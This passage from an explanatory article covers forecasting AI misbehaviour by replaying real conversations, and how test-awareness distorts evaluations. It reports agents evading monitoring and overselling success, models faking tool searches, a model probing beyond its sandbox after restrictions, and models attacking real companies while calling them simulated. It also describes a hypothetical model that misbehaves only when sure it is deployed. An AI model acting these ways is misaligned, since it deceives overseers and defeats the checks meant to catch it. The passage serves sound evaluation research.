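The simulation was more clearly useful for predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, built from real prompts that had drawn misbehavior from earlier models, did so in 7. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where they had found no violations in any model and so predicted no change.

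The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate as the prediction would have given 11.0.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Since these conversations come from the right model, any remaining difference from the real rates must come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software than it uses to serve users, and says it has since fixed this.

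### Did the replays look like tests?

Williams and colleagues compared three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified finished transcripts as tests or real use. Monitors searched the model's reasoning for the other two signs, which were metagaming (reasoning about oversight) and remarks about being tested for alignment.

| Sign | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
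|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Remark about an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The replays were much closer to real use than any of the traditional tests. The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", so its near-perfect record on traditional tests doesn't establish what the model believed during them.

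This comparison was also easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. *EvalDetectBench* found that judges rate transcripts differently depending on which model wrote them, so a new model might notice that the earlier replies are not its own.

Agents are harder to test because their next step may depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of tool calls, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only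 access to network services.

A judge then had to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and the model under test, the newer GPT-5.5, might notice flaws that the judge missed.

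### Can outsiders use public conversations?

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with OpenAI's private figures for the same models.

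For the three newest models, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and the range that covered 95% of forecasts extended to a factor of about 11. The forecasts' correlation with the real rates was 0.65. In a similar comparison, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a given category and were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but would be a weak basis for choosing between models.

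GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use. The models in the original conversations didn't have this fault, so old conversations can expose problems in a new model that the older ones lacked.

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A greater obstacle is that WildChat contains few of the kinds of tasks people now give to agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as for the others.

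Newer public data could help. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from work at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Agents seriously evaded monitoring or review in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and seriously oversold their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. A rate can therefore carry over poorly even from one group of real users to another, though the two collections also differed in models and tasks, and either could explain the gap. Researchers also can't learn about a model that nobody has used yet by counting misbehavior in finished sessions, unless they replay the sessions with that model.

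Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staged audits, and their rankings on the two measures were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973). Petri's scenarios often make models suspect they are being tested, while most WildChat prompts are ordinary requests. This might suggest that suspicion hardly affects the ranking.

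But both methods may mostly measure how well a model handles ordinary matters such as refusing requests and admitting uncertainty. Petri's rankings might then be a poor guide to the serious misconduct it was built to find, where a model's suspicion that it is being tested would matter most. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 can't rule that out, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

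### What realistic tests leave open

A replay can produce an accurate forecast without any estimate of how much the belief changes behavior. If a model suspects a test in 5% of replayed conversations and 5% of real ones, the forecast will be equally good whether suspicion prevents all misconduct or none. This is an advantage for forecasting ordinary use. But because a successful replay doesn't reveal the size of the effect, developers can't use it to correct the results of staged tests, which they still need for situations that replays don't contain.

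Many of the most serious situations are of this kind. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happened once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then reweighting the results to match real use. The office example adjusts for administrator rights with the same kind of calculation. Reweighting works only if the dangerous situation appears somewhere in the data.

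New abilities can create situations that no earlier conversation contains. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a model built for long tasks often kept trying when it met a restriction, and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, where previous models would have stopped and returned to the user. Conversations with those previous models would include few examples of what happens when an agent keeps trying. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) therefore lists fixed tests and adversarial audits alongside monitoring and deployment simulation.

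Making tests more realistic may also fail to expose a model that behaves well whenever it is unsure. *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* describes a misaligned model that misbehaves only when it is confident that the situation is real and that its actions matter. Such a model can avoid exposure without recognizing any test, as long as it can recognize some real situations and plan around them. A more realistic test might change its view from "this is a test" to "this could be real", but it would still behave well. To expose it, researchers would have to give it whatever evidence would convince it in deployment, and a simulation might not be able to reproduce that evidence if it is, for example, a lasting effect on an outside system.

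Models may also suspect they are being tested when the situation is real. GPT-5.2 classified about 1 in 20 real conversations as tests, though in many of these, users seem to have been trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, its models attacked real companies while writing that the systems were simulated. If a model takes more risks when it thinks nothing is at stake, its behavior without that belief will make it look safer than it is in real use.
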